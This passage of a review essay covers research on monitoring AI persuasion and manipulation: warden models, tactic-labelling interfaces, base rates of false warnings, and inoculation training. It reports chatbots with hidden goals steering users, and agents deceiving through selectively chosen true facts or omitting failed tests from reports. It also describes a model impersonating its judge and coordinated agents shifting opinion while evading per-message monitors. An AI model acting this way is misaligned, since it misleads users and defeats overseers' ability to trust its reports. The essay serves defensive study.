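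The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and by 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the difference could be due to chance.

The warden also interfered with honest help, reducing how often participants made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In hiring, it too often mistook ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, the honest AI kept recommending the fund with the best expected return, which the warden treated as a warning sign. The warden also reinforced some participants' worries about the worst case. An adviser who repeats a recommendation may have a hidden motive or may simply be right, and the only way to find out is to check the recommendation, in this case by calculating the expected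 returns.

Some of the unwanted effects were mild. Participants who refused the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed instead. In the board task, the warden moved people toward the better strategy when the AI was honest. The 8.6-point figure is also imprecise. If half the participants had a warden, each group had about 120 honest conversations, which gives a margin of error of around ten points either way.

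### Why a weaker warden still helped

The warden in this study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the persuader, Gemini 3 Flash. To find out how much the warden's ability matters, Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which the target was also a language model. The main comparison used 9,408 of these conversations, covering 14 scenarios and seven model families. Within each family, the strongest model tried to persuade the weakest.

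Wardens reduced hidden-goal success from 34.7% to 12.3% in these simulations, but also reduced the success of honest assistants by 14.8 points. The warden's strength made little difference.

| Warden | Hidden-goal success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the target | 13.5% |
| Mid-range model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the persuader | 10.8% |

A model that often gave in as a participant could therefore protect another copy of itself as an onlooker. One likely reason is that the onlooker has an easier job. It doesn't have to keep up its side of the conversation, and its instructions list what to look for, including false urgency, guilt and growing pressure after a refusal. Recognising these tactics probably takes less skill than using them well.

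Some of the benefit came from suspicion alone. When Wachowiak and colleagues removed the warden and told the target to watch for manipulation, the target did about as well as it did with some of the wardens, though it did better with several others. The persuader succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could send only a fixed warning of a risk than when it could explain the problem.

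These simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how people will behave, because the AI targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did.

### Labels that name the tactic

A warden has to work out from the text whether someone is manipulating the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem to test what good warnings could achieve. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The chatbot always had a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the PUPPET study.

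For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and a description of the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 participants talked with the same chatbot without the notice, tags or explanations.

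Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim in the control group and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. But before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and incentive to use, if any, and DISARM displayed that plan, which an outside monitor would not see. The researchers had first tried using a language model to recognise the tactics from the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was only 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. The 78% reduction is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a current detector would achieve.

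Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings triggered by a real classifier. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. Warnings that appeared as the classifier detected these tactics cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Among people who were also asked to write a response to each warning, the share was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from having no warnings.

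Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings didn't change that. People can evidently act on a warning without learning to spot the next attempt themselves, so the protection may end when the monitor is removed.

### Whether general distrust explains the effect

DISARM's labels may have helped people see through particular tactics, or the notice may have led them to discount everything the chatbot wrote. The control group saw neither the labels nor the notice, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

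A warning can reduce persuasion without a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear further difference.

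A warning's effect depends on what it discloses. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no disclosure and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI, which nearly everyone already knew. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The EU has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, but this experiment suggests that the requirement will do little against persuasion. Anyone who runs a covertly persuasive chatbot has a reason to lie about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

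General wariness could therefore explain much of DISARM's effect. If a plain warning had cut the 15.3-point shift by 48%, about 8 points would have remained, and the labels would account for the further drop to 3.3. This estimate is rough because the studies used different topics, models and participants.

The distrust seems mostly limited to the chatbot people are using. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall. Participants with DISARM rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Their trust in AI assistants in general also fell, but so did the control group's, and the researchers measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation.

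People were right to distrust that chatbot, since it was manipulative in every conversation. None of these three studies included an honest chatbot, so they can't show whether the same notices would lead people to reject good advice, as the warden sometimes did. It would help to add two groups, one that sees the DISARM notice while talking with an honest chatbot and one that talks with the manipulative chatbot but sees the tags under randomly chosen replies.

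### How often a warning would be right

Half of the conversations in the warden study were manipulative, but Velez and colleagues found that openings for persuasion rarely arise in ordinary use, even when a chatbot is instructed to look for them.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and one conversation in a thousand is manipulative. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 5,085 warnings, or about 2%, are correct. In an experiment where half the conversations are manipulative, about 95% of the same monitor's warnings would be correct.

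| Manipulative conversations | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Even if the monitor caught all 100 manipulative conversations, still only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one honest conversation in 1,100. Users who keep seeing false positives will probably stop reading the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated security warnings even when the threats are real.

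In the warden study, the warden prevented about 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and caused about 8.6 per 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of conversations are manipulative. If only one in a thousand is manipulative, the warden does more good than harm only if giving in to manipulation is more than about 245 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That is plausible when a stranger asks for money or an unfamiliar program requests access to a whole computer, but not when someone is choosing a hotel.

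False positives matter less if a warning triggers a second check instead of going straight to the user. In the example, manipulation is about 18 times as common in flagged conversations as in conversations overall, so the flagged ones are a good place for an auditor to start. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would cut the 5,085 flags to about 331, of which 81 would be right.

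The base rate may be much higher in oversight than in ordinary chat. An AI agent rewarded in training for winning approval could mislead its reviewer in one report out of ten, in which case most of this monitor's warnings would be correct. An organisation can estimate its own rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of reports, including ones the monitor did not flag.

### True statements that mislead

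Checking facts seems likely to reduce false positives, because a false statement is more concrete evidence than a suspicious tone, but it can miss manipulation that uses true statements. Costello and colleagues' chatbot could still promote conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate, and an experiment with AI targets found that deception can rely mainly on true statements.

In *Which Truths to Tell* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Idaho, Starace had language-model agents explore a dungeon in a text-based game while an adversary inferred their motives from their behaviour and tried to mislead them. The adversary reduced the share of high-performing games from 71.6% to 57.8%. Of its successful deceptions, 88.5% relied on true statements with misleading emphasis, which even a perfect fact-checker would have missed, and 10.5% involved fabricated claims. The exact shares depend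 on how Starace built the adversary and may be quite different when chatbots talk with people.

Models can also choose this method knowingly. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. It quotes the private reasoning of a model that was hiding its real motive from a colleague: "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts."

A monitor can check an agent's answer for omissions if it has the information the agent had. *DECOR* (2026) describes a method that splits this information into small units, estimates how much each one matters, and checks whether the answer omits it, obscures it with vague language or shifts to something irrelevant. Suppose an agent runs twenty tests, eight of which fail, and its report describes only the twelve that passed. A fact-checker would confirm all twelve statements, but comparing the report with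 the test log would reveal the eight failures it omitted.

An organisation that runs its own agents can keep such a log, but someone using another company's chatbot usually can't see what it left out. Every good summary omits most of its source, so the method will produce false positives unless it correctly judges which omissions matter. A complete report can also mislead through the order of its points. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort facts to serve a goal, draws on earlier research showing that the precision of numbers also affects how people interpret them. The belief-movement test can't catch these cases either, because it misses well-chosen evidence.

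### Influence spread over many agents

Even a complete record of one conversation won't reveal influence that is spread across many conversations. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions among 200 language-model agents whose starting views came from real Reddit users. They then added 80 coordinated agents that argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. Opposition to capitalism among the original agents ended at 35.2%, compared with 2.0% without the added agents. Opposition to abortion ended at 20.0% instead of 7.5%, but opposition to feminism barely changed.

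In the abortion discussion, groups of 5 or 20 coordinated agents had no detectable effect, but groups of 40 or more did. A single persuader could also have an effect if everyone saw its posts. In a smaller simulation with 50 of the human-like agents, one such persuader raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%.

The effect also depended on how long the 80 agents stayed. Opposition to abortion ended 1 point higher than it would have without them when they left after 10 rounds, and 5.5 points higher when they left after 30. A platform that investigates late may therefore find that opinions have changed but find no trace of the accounts that changed them.

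Each post in such a campaign can pass for an ordinary opinion, so a monitor that judges messages one at a time will find little. He, Shen and colleagues propose looking for accounts that post in sync, unusual patterns in who interacts with whom, and unexpected shifts in opinion. They have not tested these signals. The people in their simulation were language models, which may follow a visible majority more readily than real people do, and the researchers tracked the views expressed in posts, which can differ from private beliefs. The thresholds are therefore unlikely to hold in a real population.

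An overseer faces a smaller version of this problem when several agents report on the same piece of work. Suppose the overseer is initially 30% confident that the work is sound, and a favourable report is twice as likely if the work is sound as if it isn't. Five independent favourable reports should raise that confidence to 93%. But if four of the agents merely repeat what the first one found, the five reports count as one and should raise it only to 46%. The wording of the reports wouldn't reveal the repetition, so the overseer has to know what evidence each agent examined and whether that agent had read the others' reports first.

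### Whether the monitor can itself be influenced

A warden reads everything the manipulator writes, so the manipulator can try to influence the warden too. The persuader's instructions in the warden study didn't mention a warden, so the results show how well wardens work against a persuader that isn't trying to evade them. A persuader that knew about the warden could avoid appeals to guilt and urgency and rely on selectively chosen facts. It could also address the warden directly. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to impersonate its judge, and a warden that reads unfiltered text may be vulnerable to the same tactic.

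The warden can also persuade users. Participants gave it an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5, and its mistaken warnings appear to have changed some of their decisions. Whoever controls the warden could therefore steer users while appearing to protect them. A warden could also steer users by accident. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a biased warden might treat some values or groups of people as more suspect than others, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty monitors turned users away from accurate content.

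In a tougher trial, researchers would tell the persuader about the warden and let it practise on a copy. They would then measure how much manipulation gets past the warden and how often the persuader tricks it into discrediting honest advice. The classifier in *AI Watchdog* has downloadable weights so that users can run it independently of the chatbot's developer, which means attackers could already practise on it this way.

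### Training people to resist

People could also learn to resist manipulation before a conversation starts. Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposed using AI to find out what they need to learn. Developers would train one AI, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements already known to be true or false, using manipulation if it works. A second AI would study the conversations and pick out techniques that people can understand. The developers would then train human overseers and simple detectors to recognize these techniques, and repeat the process for each new generation of models. They would release only models without the manipulation training, so the detectors' training should already cover most of the tricks a released model might try.

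Davidson is particularly interested in techniques that work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that current models already have some. But the proposal has serious drawbacks, most of which Davidson acknowledges. The techniques might leak before anyone has built a defence, some might be too subtle for people to understand, and a model might use different ones in new situations. The method would also miss some omissions, such as when a chatbot undermines a group by never mentioning anything good about it.

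*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea of practising on weak examples to the psychologist William McGuire, who suggested in 1961 that exposure to weakened arguments could protect people against stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. A later meta-analysis found that the protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover. Researchers have since shown 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

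Results with AI are mixed. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, with examples of how models learn to persuade. Another 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video, but the true reduction could plausibly be from 4% to 65%.

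Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the training may have made people more resistant to honest requests as well. It may also have made them more discerning, because among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the swindler than untrained ones did. But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the groups were small.

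In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, warnings during the conversation reduced how often people followed steered recommendations. Briefing people about manipulative tactics in advance had no clear effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five earlier studies, with 7,286 people in total, in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it. The training made them better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

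None of these studies used techniques that an AI had discovered by practising on people, so the central step of Davidson's plan still needs a trial. The proposal is to run it on the people who oversee AI systems, ideally during their normal work, when they don't expect more deception than usual. A software company could give its reviewers faulty changes in a safe copy of the code, each with a persuasive note written by an AI, and record which ones they approve.
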